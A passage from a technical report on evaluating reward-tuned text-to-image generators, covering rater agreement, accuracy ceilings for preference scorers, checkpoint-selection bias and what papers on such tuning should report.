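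With 30 votes, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. If there are no ties, one method has to win at least 21 of the 30 comparisons, or 70 percent, for the result to be significant. A method that people preferred 60 percent of the time would reach that less than one time in five. The annotator is also an author, who may recognize the new method's images and hopes they will win, and more votes from the same person wouldn't fix that. Han and colleagues don't say whether they hid which method made each image or randomized the sides on which the images appeared. The study is best read as a careful look at 30 examples, and the falling held-out scores are stronger evidence of drift.

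### What papers leave out

Readers can do this arithmetic only if a paper reports the numbers. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, most of them from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022, and found human evaluations in only 20. They counted how many of those 20 reported each detail:

| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
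| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Ratings per sample | 4 |
| Raters' pay | 3 |
| Raters' qualifications | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

So for at least 16 of the 20, a reader couldn't tell whether 500 votes meant 500 pairs or 100 pairs judged five times. The survey is too old to describe current practice, but the *ROCM* study had the same gap in 2025. Han and colleagues reported far more, including the facts that make their study weak, so readers can give it the right weight.

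Even a well-reported study may produce different numbers when someone repeats it. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), which used paid contractors to judge whether images matched their prompts, warns that other raters might give somewhat different results, although the general trend should hold. Publishing the individual votes, with an anonymous label for each rater, helps most because other researchers can calculate the agreement and correlations themselves.

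### Votes from Arena

Arena can supply far more votes than most researchers could pay for. Its users choose between two images without knowing which generators made them. Like Pick-a-Pic's users, they judge images for prompts they wrote themselves, which are closer to real use than benchmark prompts.

The ratings in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* also show how precise such votes can be. They implied win rates of about 60 percent for the tuned FLUX.2-dev and 53 percent for the tuned Ideogram 4. FLUX.2-dev's ratings have margins of 13 points for the tuned version and 14 for the untuned one. If these are independent 95 percent margins, its win rate is between 57 and 62 percent, which is a solid improvement. Ideogram 4's margins of 13 and 4 points put its win rate between 51 and 55 percent, so its improvement could be close to zero.

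The evaluator gives up most of the control discussed above. Voters decide how long to look, on what screen, and how many votes to cast. The two versions of a generator are also tested on different prompts. Some voters are careless, so the researchers filtered them out before training their scorer on Arena's votes. They also removed vague one-line requests from the prompts they used for tuning.

A larger problem is that the same population supplied the votes behind the training reward and then judged the tuned generators. A higher rating is evidence that these voters like the images more, which no automatic scorer can provide. But if they tend to vote quickly for rich colour and overlook a missing object, the reward and the rating will rise together. A separate group of raters who check each image against its prompt would be more likely to notice the missing object.

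The live votes also couldn't show a decline, because the researchers entered only models tuned on their successful combinations of rewards. Nobody knows whether Arena's voters would have objected to the missing content that Gemini detected in images from models tuned on a preference reward alone. Researchers could test this by entering an early and a late checkpoint from one of those tuning runs and having the site pair them directly.

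## Where human raters disagree

Raters disagree about many images, even when a well-designed study gives a precise win rate. In the datasets used to train the best-known scorers, two raters who see the same pair choose different images about a fifth to a third of the time. This disagreement limits the measured accuracy of any scorer. It also makes it harder to choose a gold standard, because the evaluator must decide whose judgement counts.

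### How often raters agree

| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Two annotators | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | Two researchers | 71.2% |
| ImageReward | A researcher and the majority of annotators | 73.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | An outside annotator and the prompt's author | 68.0% |
| HPDv2 | Two labellers | 78.1% |
| HPDv2 | One labeller and the average ranking | 85.0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Pick-a-Pic's scoring gives half points for some ties, so random guessing scores 56.8 percent instead of 50. HPDv2's test set includes many easy pairs, in which one image comes from a much worse generator than the other. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on only 778 pairs from 40 prompts and report a spread of 11.1 points for the researchers, so the researchers' lead over the annotators could be due to chance.

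Xu and colleagues also report that a single annotator matched the annotators' majority only 53.9 percent of the time, and Wu and colleagues repeat the figure as a human baseline. The figure is hard to believe because two single annotators matched each other 65.3 percent of the time, and if people vote independently, one vote should match the majority at least as often as it matches another single vote. An evaluator shouldn't use the 53.9 percent figure to claim that a scorer beats people.

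All these raters except Pick-a-Pic's had passed some kind of screening, so the general public might agree with each other less. The company that worked with Xu and colleagues turned away applicants who often disagreed with the researchers and the other annotators. Wu and colleagues hired 61 percent of applicants, including some who disagreed with the checkers but could explain their choices.

### Similar generators, less agreement

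Agreement depends heavily on which generators made the images. Wu and colleagues report it for every pair of sources in HPDv2's test set, and also give HPSv2's accuracy for the same pairs:

| Images from | Agreement between raters | HPSv2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% | 98.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E 2 | 66.0% | 78.5% |
| VQ-Diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP | 65.3% | 51.5% |
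| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% | 67.5% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% | 51.5% |

Rater agreement in HPDv2 ranges from 61.6 to 93.1 percent depending on which generators are compared, and it is generally lowest when they are similar in quality. A tuned checkpoint and its base model are usually similar in quality, so an evaluator comparing them should expect agreement in the sixties rather than the overall 78.1 percent.

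Rater disagreement doesn't explain every low accuracy, however. Raters agreed with each other about as often when comparing the two Stable Diffusion versions as when comparing VQ-Diffusion with VQGAN+CLIP, but HPSv2 got 72.0 percent right on the first comparison and 51.5 percent on the second. HPSv2's training data contained no images from VQ-Diffusion or VQGAN+CLIP, which probably explains the difference.

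An evaluator should report agreement beside the win rate, because very different generators can have the same win rate. Suppose a tuned generator wins 55 percent of votes. If votes on every pair of images split 55 to 45, two raters agree only 50.5 percent of the time, and people can barely tell the generators apart. If everyone prefers the tuned image on 55 prompts and the base image on the other 45, agreement is 100 percent. In that case tuning has clearly helped on some prompts and hurt on others, and the evaluator should examine the 45 prompts where the tuned generator lost.

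### The agreement ceiling

When raters disagree, no scorer can match all of their votes. The agreement ceiling is the highest preference accuracy that any scorer could reach. To derive it, let $p$ be the share of people who would choose the more popular image in a pair, so $p$ is at least 0.5, and let $m=2p-1$ be the margin. Two independent raters agree if both choose the popular image or both choose the other one, which happens with probability

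$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\frac{1+m^2}{2}.$$

The best possible scorer always picks the popular image, so it matches one rater's vote with probability $p=(1+m)/2$. Averaging over all pairs gives the agreement rate $a$ and the ceiling $C$:

$$a=\frac{1+\mathbb E[m^2]}{2},\qquad C=\frac{1+\mathbb E[m]}{2}.$$

Since $m$ lies between 0 and 1, $m^2$ is never larger than $m$, so $C$ is at least $a$. The average of $m$ also can't exceed the square root of the average of $m^2$, which is $\sqrt{2a-1}$. Therefore

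$$a\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other 65.3 percent of the time, so the highest accuracy a scorer could reach in predicting a single annotator's choices is between 65.3 and 77.7 percent. The limit is 77.7 percent if annotators split 77.7 to 22.3 on every pair. It is 65.3 percent if they are unanimous on 30.6 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, where even a perfect scorer can only guess.

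A scorer with 67 percent accuracy could therefore be close to the ceiling, the highest accuracy that rater disagreement allows, or more than ten points below it. MPS reaches 67.5 percent on ImageReward's test set, so the ceiling there is probably above the bottom of the range. It could also be above 77.7 percent, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. Measuring agreement on the test pairs would show where the ceiling is, and collecting about ten votes per pair, as in HPDv2's test set, would also show how the votes split across pairs.

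### Why beating a rater isn't superhuman

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman because it predicted users' choices 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for human annotators. The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and their answers counted as correct when they matched the choice of the user who wrote the prompt. The researchers say the claim covers only annotators who don't know the user's idea and motivation.

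The margin is also small for a test of 500 examples. The scoring may have favoured PickScore because the researchers had calibrated when it should predict a tie, while the annotators used their own judgment.

Even a larger margin wouldn't show that a scorer measures quality better than people do. A rater's vote reflects that person's mistakes and tastes, so it matches another person's vote at rate $a$. A scorer trained on votes from thousands of people can learn which image is usually more popular and reach $C$, which is normally higher than $a$. It can do this without detecting anything in the images that people miss. It will also learn any bias that most raters share.

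HPSv2's 83.3 percent accuracy on HPDv2 is probably best compared with the 85.0 percent agreement between one labeller and the average ranking, which is slightly higher, rather than with the 78.1 percent agreement between two labellers. HPSv2's accuracies for individual pairs of generators are all multiples of a quarter of a percent, which suggests that Wu and colleagues compared it with one combined label for each of 400 image pairs.

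### What a majority can settle

Testing a scorer against a majority vote raises the highest agreement it can reach, but only when raters tend to prefer one image in a pair. The table shows this limit at the two extremes, using the 65.3 percent agreement rate. With ten raters, a coin toss breaks ties.

| The label comes from | Every pair splits 77.7 to 22.3 | Every pair is unanimous or evenly split |
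|---|---|---|
| One rater | 77.7% | 65.3% |
| Majority of three | 87.3% | 65.3% |
| Majority of ten | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Extra votes don't help in the right-hand column because neither image in the evenly split pairs is more popular, so the majority label for those pairs is random.

Even in the middle column, a clear majority has two possible explanations. Everyone may prefer the same image but pick the wrong one 22.3 percent of the time through inattention, in which case the majority vote corrects the mistakes. Or 22.3 percent of people may prefer the other image. The majority label is just as reliable in that case, but those people still get the image they like less. One vote per person on each pair can't distinguish the two cases.

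An evaluator can separate them by showing some pairs to the same people twice. Suppose people repeat their own choice at rate $r$, their slips are independent, and two people would agree at rate $t$ if neither made any slips. Then

$$2a-1=(2r-1)(2t-1).$$

If people repeat their own choices 85 percent of the time (an invented figure) and agree with each other 65.3 percent of the time, then $2t-1=0.306/0.70$, and $t$, the agreement rate without slips, is about 72 percent. Removing every slip would raise agreement by only about seven points, and the remaining disagreement would come from stable differences between people. In a real study, raters might remember their earlier answers, which would make the repeat rate $r$ too high and slips look rarer than they are.

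Slips pull the win rate towards 50 percent. With the numbers above, a true win rate of 60 percent would appear as about 58 percent. Inattention that is unrelated to the images can therefore make overoptimization look milder than it is, but it can't make a decline look like an improvement.

### Four causes of disagreement

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to reduce. In Otani and colleagues' crowdsourcing experiment, the slowest group of workers agreed with one another far more than the fastest group did. Task design also affects agreement. Kirstain and colleagues tried several versions of their app and found higher agreement with two images and a tie button than with four images or with two images and no tie button.

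Unclear prompts cause disagreement even among careful raters. Xu and colleagues give "a brand new medium" as an example, and let annotators mark prompts whose intention they couldn't work out. A prompt can also contradict itself, as when a DiffusionDB user asks for a "renaissance oil painting" that is also "hyperrealist". Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite prompts, which makes such prompts easier to judge but discards part of what the user asked for. Both teams mention machine translation of the prompts in their instructions and tell annotators to search online for terms they don't recognize. Two raters could therefore disagree because only one looked up an artist's name.

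People also give different weights to looks and to matching the prompt. Suppose one image matches the prompt better by two points but looks worse by one. Someone who puts a weight of $w$ on matching the prompt and $1-w$ on looks will choose it if $2w>1-w$, or $w>1/3$. People on either side of that value will choose different images even if they agree on how well each one matches the prompt and how good it looks.

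Written rules can reduce this kind of disagreement within a dataset, but different projects choose different rules. HPSv2's labellers put looks first. ImageReward's annotators usually put fidelity and harmlessness above matching the prompt, but reversed the order if one image matched the prompt clearly better and was only slightly worse otherwise. Raters from the two projects could therefore disagree even if they all followed their instructions. Asking about looks and prompt match separately avoids the problem, though someone still has to decide how to combine the answers.

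The remaining source of disagreement is personal taste. Wu and colleagues concede that it is usually hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from noise or from different aesthetic standards. Their dataset can't settle the question because it doesn't record which labeller made each choice.

### What 631 users' choices reveal about taste

Pick-a-Pic identifies its users by anonymous labels. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used these labels to test whether a person's past choices predict their later ones better than everyone's choices do.

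They first had a vision-language model mark which of about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, palettes and moods, appeared in each of 50,000 images. A second network compressed these into 50 dimensions, and the researchers trained an evaluator to score any image along them. Each user $u$ then gets a personal reward,

$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u^{\top}s(c,x),$$

where $s(c,x)$ contains the 50 scores for image $x$ and prompt $c$, and $\lambda_u$ contains that user's weights. The weights combine a part that all users share with a personal deviation, which helps when someone has made few choices.

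Bai and colleagues set aside 50 choices from each of 631 users and fitted personal weights to each user's remaining choices. These weights predicted 77.1 percent of the held-out choices, compared with 69.5 percent for shared weights. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in all four groups of users, from those with 11 to 20 training choices to those with more than 60. If disagreement were only noise, personal weights shouldn't have helped, so this is good evidence that at least part of the disagreement reflects stable taste.

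The size of the gain is less certain. Bai and colleagues describe setting aside pairs rather than whole prompts, so choices about the same prompt may have ended up on both sides of the split. Consecutive pairs also share an image, because Pick-a-Pic's app keeps the winning image on screen for the next choice. With such overlap, the personal weights could have learned what the user wanted from that prompt rather than the user's lasting taste. Splitting by prompt would remove this doubt. The accuracies also can't be compared with PickScore's 70.5 percent, which comes from a test that includes ties.

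Bai and colleagues then used the personal rewards to adjust the starting noise of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, given a profile of each user's recorded choices, chose the personalized image over the ordinary one 63.0 percent of the time. The personalized images showed no such gain on general scorers, winning 47.6 percent of comparisons on PickScore, 52.0 on HPS, 49.1 on CLIP and 45.4 on the aesthetic predictor.

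When a generator is personalized, its training reward may rise while held-out scores stay flat only because the training reward measures one person's taste and the held-out scorers measure average taste. In an ordinary cross-reward test, the same pattern would look like overoptimization. The evidence is incomplete because a model judged the new images, and the 631 users never saw them. A personalized generator needs to be tested by having its own user choose between the images without knowing which is which.

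### Preferences that no single score can represent

Differences in taste can also make the majority contradict itself. Suppose three equally large groups rank three images of the same scene:

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Photograph | Painting | Cartoon |
| B | Painting | Cartoon | Photograph |
| C | Cartoon | Photograph | Painting |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer a photograph to a painting, two-thirds prefer the painting to a cartoon, and two-thirds prefer the cartoon to the photograph. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. A scorer that gives each image one number has to put the three in some order, so it will contradict the majority on at least one pair, however much data it has.

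Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that tuning should therefore use the probability that people prefer one image to another, without first converting it to a score. They treat tuning as a game between two generators, each trying to win as many comparisons as possible while staying close to a reference model. At the equilibrium, no rival can do better against the generator than the generator does against itself. In the example above, if the reference makes the three images equally often, the equilibrium generator does too. Tuning on a single score, without a penalty for moving away from the reference, would push the generator towards one image, even though there is another that two-thirds of people prefer to it.

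The argument is sound, but its practical importance depends on how common such cycles are among images. Hu and colleagues cite research on human decisions to support the claim that people's preferences can be cyclic. Their method also needs a way to predict which of two new images people would prefer. If a scorer such as PickScore makes those predictions, they can never form a cycle, so the method can't learn one.

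HPDv2's test set could help answer the question because ten people ranked the same nine or ten images for each of 400 prompts. Researchers could count how often the majority preferences form a cycle and compare that count with the number expected by chance when several images are nearly tied.

An evaluator can run the same check on the base model, the peak checkpoint and the final checkpoint by comparing all three pairs directly. If the peak beats the base model, the final checkpoint beats the peak, and the base model beats the final checkpoint, no single quality score can describe the result. Such a cycle could easily be due to chance if the margins are only a few points.

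### How HPSv3's filter removes contested pairs

Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 raters annotate each image pair. Of these pairs, they trained HPSv3 only on those above 95 percent confidence, which excluded most of the disagreement.

How strict this is depends on what the confidence measures. If it is the share of raters who chose the same image, they must be unanimous, because even 18 out of 19 is only 94.7 percent. (Elsewhere, the paper uses a threshold of 90 percent agreement, which would allow one dissenter in a group of ten or more.) If it is the statistical confidence that most people would choose that image, eight votes out of nine would be enough under a standard calculation, but seven wouldn't. The table shows how many pairs would remain with nine raters.

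| How people in general would split | Kept if all nine must agree | Kept if eight of nine are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 38.7% | 77.5% |
| 75 to 25 | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| 60 to 40 | 1.0% | 7.4% |

Under either reading, the filter removes nearly all the close comparisons, which are common when one image comes from a base model and the other from its tuned version. The remaining pairs are most useful for training a scorer to recognize faults that almost everyone dislikes.

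The filter could also make HPSv3 overconfident. Under the usual preference formula, a pair that splits raters 60 to 40 should have a score difference of 0.41. A scorer trained only on pairs where raters mostly agreed has no examples that call for such a small difference, so it may predict near-unanimity where people are divided. Evaluators should therefore check HPSv3's score differences against real votes before converting them into expected win rates.

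The effect is probably weaker than the filter alone suggests. The Midjourney pairs did not go through it, since their labels are users' own choices, and nearly half of the training mixture came from older datasets. Another option is to keep contested pairs and train on the actual split in rater votes. PickScore's loss already accepts a target of 0.5 for a tie, so it could also accept 0.6 for a 60/40 split.

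### Whose judgement should be gold

Majority preference is the natural gold standard for a generator used by the general public, since it reflects what most users would choose. However, the majority in a published dataset isn't a majority of the public. Ma and colleagues admitted only raters who matched professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and ImageReward's annotators had to agree with the researchers. This screening let the experts' preferences influence the majority vote.

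Treating expert judgement as ground truth makes sense when the question has a right answer. Someone who knows anatomy is better at spotting an impossible elbow, and a majority that overlooks it is mistaken. It makes less sense for questions of taste, where experts also disagree. The 20 artists who labelled the test pairs for Ma and colleagues reached 80 percent convergence. If this means that a typical artist matched the panel's choice on 80 percent of pairs, they would have failed the 16-out-of-20 test more than a third of the time. The higher agreement among ImageReward's researchers, if it is real, may come from having written the rules rather than from better judgement.

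The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of judgements instead of a single gold label. If 60 percent of people prefer an image, a scorer that predicts 0.6 is right and one that predicts 0.95 is badly overconfident, but preference accuracy counts both as correct. The squared error is 0 for the first prediction and about 0.12 for the second.

The distribution of preferences across raters can also change whether a generator counts as overoptimized. Suppose seven people in ten choose the final checkpoint over the peak checkpoint 65 percent of the time, and the other three choose it only 30 percent of the time. The final checkpoint's overall win rate is 54.5 percent, so the extra training helped by majority preference, even though it made the images clearly worse for three users in ten. Detecting such a group takes around 100 votes from each person for a margin of ten points either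 way, which is expensive and conflicts with the usual advice to spread votes over many raters.

For most tests of overoptimization, a combination of standards works best. Careful or expert raters should decide whether an image has malformed hands, wrong counts or garbled lettering, because those questions have right answers, and a popular vote shouldn't overrule them. For everything else, the full distribution of votes is the most faithful standard, with the majority's win rate as its summary. An evaluator who keeps every vote with an anonymous rater label can calculate both, and can later check whether a small average gain came from everyone liking the images slightly more or from one group's gains outweighing another's losses.

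## Reaching a verdict when the measures conflict

Scores, diversity figures and human votes for the same generator often conflict. Counting how many measures rose is a poor way to resolve this, because some share errors with the training reward and others measure different things.

### An invented evaluation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer tunes a generator on PickScore and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. An evaluator generates images for 1,000 prompts that weren't used in training and scores them with HPSv2 and ImageReward. A vision-language judge also compares each checkpoint's images with the base model's. Score gains are measured in standard deviations of the base model's scores, and a change between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.03.

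| Checkpoint | PickScore (training reward) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Judge's win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Step 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Step 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 62% |
| Step 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 58% |

Human raters then compare each checkpoint with the base model. They cast one vote per question on each of 1,000 image pairs, so every win rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. Diversity is the mean DINO distance between images generated from the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's.

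| Checkpoint | Diversity, all images | Diversity, acceptable images | Preferred overall | Better looking | Better match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 96% | 99% | 55% (52–58) | 56% | 52% |
| Step 1,000 | 88% | 97% | 60% (57–63) | 62% | 54% |
| Step 1,500 | 70% | 76% | 57% (54–60) | 63% | 48% |
| Step 2,000 | 45% | 47% | 50% (47–53) | 61% | 38% |

Before collecting any votes, the evaluator used ImageReward on 300 other prompts to pick step 1,000 as the likely peak. The evaluator also declared that the verdict on overoptimization would be based on a direct human comparison of steps 1,000 and 2,000.

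Step 500 is a modest improvement. Every score is up, people prefer the images, and variety has hardly changed.

Step 1,000 is the best checkpoint. Its images are 12 percent less diverse than the base model's, but its acceptable images are only 3 percent less diverse, so most of the lost variety came from failed images.

At step 1,500 the measures start to conflict. HPSv2 is still rising, and ImageReward's fall of 0.04 could be chance. People still prefer the images to the base model's. When they compare them directly with images from step 1,000, they choose the later ones 47 percent of the time (44–50), which doesn't quite establish a decline. But the win rate on prompt match has fallen by six points, which is unlikely to be chance, and the images have lost a quarter of their useful variety. The extra 500 steps brought no gain that people could see, so the generator is probably already overoptimized,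 and the developer should keep step 1,000.

Step 2,000 is overoptimized, because people choose it over step 1,000 only 40 percent of the time (37–43) in the deciding comparison. An evaluator who had compared it only with the base model might have called the tuning harmless, since it scored higher on both held-out scorers, won with the judge and split people evenly.

The scorers' histories help explain the conflict. HPSv2 shares PickScore's backbone, and its raters put looks first. According to Ban and colleagues, ImageReward gives more weight than PickScore to whether the image matches the prompt. A generator that makes prettier pictures while leaving out requested content would therefore keep raising its HPSv2 score after its ImageReward score had stopped rising. The judge's 58 percent suggests that it also failed to detect some of the omissions.

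### When scores rise and people are unmoved

If held-out scores rise but the human win rate stays near 50 percent, the evaluator can claim higher scores but not better images. The votes are stronger evidence against an improvement when their margin of error is small.

If the margin is small, the next step is to audit tail pairs. Scoring mistakes that mostly favour the tuned images would suggest a shared error. If the mistakes are balanced, the score changes for individual prompts would show whether tuning mainly fixed a few terrible images.

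Automatic judges can also disagree about how large an improvement is. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the base Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned on GenEval. The base model made 16 images for each of 398 prompts, and a vision-language model picked one to compare with a single image from the tuned model. In the test Bhatnagar planned in advance, an image counted as correct only if a detector and a vision-language judge both passed it. The tuned model led by 9.3 percentage points.

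People found smaller leads of 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks. On the images from the first check, scoring with the detector alone gave almost twice the lead that people found, and scoring with the vision-language judge alone gave no lead. The detector resembled the training reward and rejected more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's. The vision-language judge resembled the model that had picked the base images, and accepted more of that model's mistakes.

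Human judgement could settle this conflict because the question had a right answer, and two of the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images.

### When scores fall and people are pleased

A lower held-out score doesn't by itself outweigh a clear human preference. The scorer may penalize extra detail, as older scorers seem to, or reflect the tastes of other raters. The evaluator can still say that the raters in the study prefer the tuned images, but should report the lower score too.

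The raters may also have missed a flaw that the scorer detected. If the falling score measures prompt match, a second group of raters should check the images against their prompts without a time limit. These raters should not come from the population whose choices trained the reward. If they find missing objects, the first group's overall preference is still real, but the generator has become worse at following instructions. If they find nothing wrong, the scorer is probably inaccurate for this kind of image.

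### When single images improve but variety is lost

Both results can be correct, and which matters more depends on how people use the generator. Suppose each image from the base model has an independent 40 percent chance of satisfying a user. A collapsed generator makes the same image every time, and that image satisfies 55 percent of users. The collapsed generator is better for someone who sees one image. If the user sees four images, the chance that at least one is satisfying rises to $1-0.6^4$, or 87 percent, with the base model but stays at 55 percent with the collapsed generator.

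Real attempts aren't independent, because some prompts are hard for every seed. In Bhatnagar's study, about four-fifths of the prompts didn't specify an object's position. On these, a person who looked through up to three base images found a correct one about as often as a single tuned image was correct. On prompts that did specify a position, people found a correct image among eight base images for 52 percent of prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92 percent. One person searched the images for each prompt, which may have favoured the base model somewhat. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a weaker generator on some prompts but not on others.

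The verdict should rest on human raters' comparisons of image sets, each with as many images as users normally see. An evaluator who has compared only single images should make claims only about single images.

### When raters are divided by criterion

At step 2,000, people preferred the tuned images' looks 61 percent of the time but their match to the prompt only 38 percent of the time. Overall preference was 50 percent because this group of raters, with these prompts, happened to weigh the gain and the loss about equally, not because the generator was unchanged.

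Breaking the votes down by prompt would show whether the losses come mainly from long prompts with many requirements. If so, the generator might suit people who type a few words but not those who write detailed instructions. Breaking the votes down by rater would show whether some people consistently put looks first, although this requires many votes per person. The evaluator should also report separately how often requested objects are missing.

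### How selection uses up a held-out scorer

In the invented evaluation, step 1,000 was chosen partly for its high ImageReward score, so that score is no longer independent evidence that step 1,000 is good. A scorer becomes part of the objective once someone uses its scores to choose checkpoints, settings or methods, even if no gradient passes through it.

Some of the harm is luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true gain of 0.30 on ImageReward, and each measured gain has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the 20 will on average be

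$$0.30+1.87\,\sigma.$$

If the gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, then $\sigma=1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts.

| Prompts used for selection | Expected score of the best of 20 | Expected score of that checkpoint on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With 45 prompts, choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint almost doubles the reported gain, even though all the checkpoints are equally good. Checkpoints from one run make similar images for the same prompts, so their errors are usually correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the inflation by about 30 percent. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes drawing new prompts and seeds for each checkpoint to avoid selection bias. This keeps one unusual set of prompts from affecting the whole curve, but it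 also makes the errors more independent, so reporting only the highest score would inflate the gain more.

Scoring noise can be large enough to affect which checkpoint looks best. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scored each checkpoint twice with the same seed, changing only the numerical precision and batching. The differences between the two scores had a spread of 1.81 points across 82 runs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 3.35 points across 40 runs of a FLUX.2 model. If these spreads are standard deviations and both scorings were equally noisy, picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would inflate its score by about 2.4 points for Stable Diffusion and 4.4 for FLUX.2.

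Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much selection inflates a checkpoint's apparent lead in language models. For each of 75 training runs, they picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. The real gain from choosing an earlier checkpoint may be larger for image generators, because reward tuning can damage them badly late in a run. Measuring that gain requires prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

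Retesting on new prompts corrects for luck in the choice of prompts but not for the scorer's own errors. Suppose a developer tries 20 training settings whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, and ImageReward's errors in scoring them have the same standard deviation. Even with unlimited prompts, the highest-scoring setting will appear about 0.26 better than average, and half of that will be error. ImageReward will show the same 0.26 advantage on new prompts, while a scorer with unrelated errors would show about 0.13. The final test therefore needs a different scorer as well as different prompts.

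*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports conflicting win rates for one checkpoint. It was selected as the best of five on 1,000 prompts with Gemini as the judge, and its win rate on those same prompts was 64.2 percent. Its win rate was 56.1 percent when GPT-5.4 judged those prompts, and 56.3 percent on 791 prompts from another benchmark. Luck in choosing among five checkpoints would raise the first figure by only about 1.5 points, so it can't explain most of either drop.

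The researchers attribute the smaller gains on the other benchmark to its simpler prompts. That is plausible, but their method lost 7.8 points when the prompts changed, while an earlier method they retrained for comparison lost only 3.3. They may have fitted their method to the first set of prompts during development, though the difference between the two drops could also be chance.

Selection also happens across a field. If most papers report PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and researchers abandon methods that do badly on them, the published methods have been selected for high scores on those metrics, though no single paper shows this. Public leaderboards have a similar problem. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers entered two identical copies of a vision-language model on Chatbot Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.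 Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points, so the gap is noise, but a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained four places without improving the model.

A measure can also become less useful for other reasons. *EPIC* (2026) treats GenEval as secondary evidence because many generators now score near its maximum and its detector rejects images that appear correct.

The best protection is to divide the prompts and scorers before training starts. For a generator tuned on PickScore, the developer could choose a checkpoint using ImageReward on 300 prompts, then test it once on 1,000 other prompts with UnifiedReward, a checklist and a human study. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a language-model paper, separates its prompts this way.

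Developers can also choose checkpoints by the training reward alone, which leaves every held-out scorer unused. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) selects the first checkpoint at which the training reward reaches a set threshold. With any selection method, a developer who changes the generator after seeing the final results needs new prompts, and preferably a new scorer, for the next final test.

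### What to report

Bhatnagar's paper is a good model for reporting. It lists each rule in the advance plan with its outcome, every departure from the plan, and which human checks came only after the main result. The plan is a dated file in a private repository, however, so readers can't easily verify it. A report on reward tuning should state:

- the training reward and its version, and every other scorer that influenced training or the choice of checkpoints, settings or methods;
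- the base model, guidance scale, sampler and resolution, and whether another model rewrote the prompts;
- which prompts served for training, for selection and for the final test, and how many images each prompt received;
- how many checkpoints, settings and training seeds the developers tried, and the rule that picked the winner;
- each scorer's result at every checkpoint, with an interval, rather than one average over several scorers;
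- within-prompt diversity beside the base model's, for acceptable images as well as all images;
- the exact questions that raters answered, the numbers of raters, pairs, votes and ties, and how often raters agreed;
- a direct human comparison of the final checkpoint with an earlier one, as well as with the base model;
- the dates of the human votes, because raters' standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that people marked both answers from unchanged language models as bad more often over time, by an average of 1.40 points a month. Comparison with other unchanged models from the same period reduced this drift to 0.19 points;
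- what the evaluators decided only after seeing results, and any measure that they ran but left out of the main text;
- images for a random sample of prompts, and the individual votes with anonymous rater labels.
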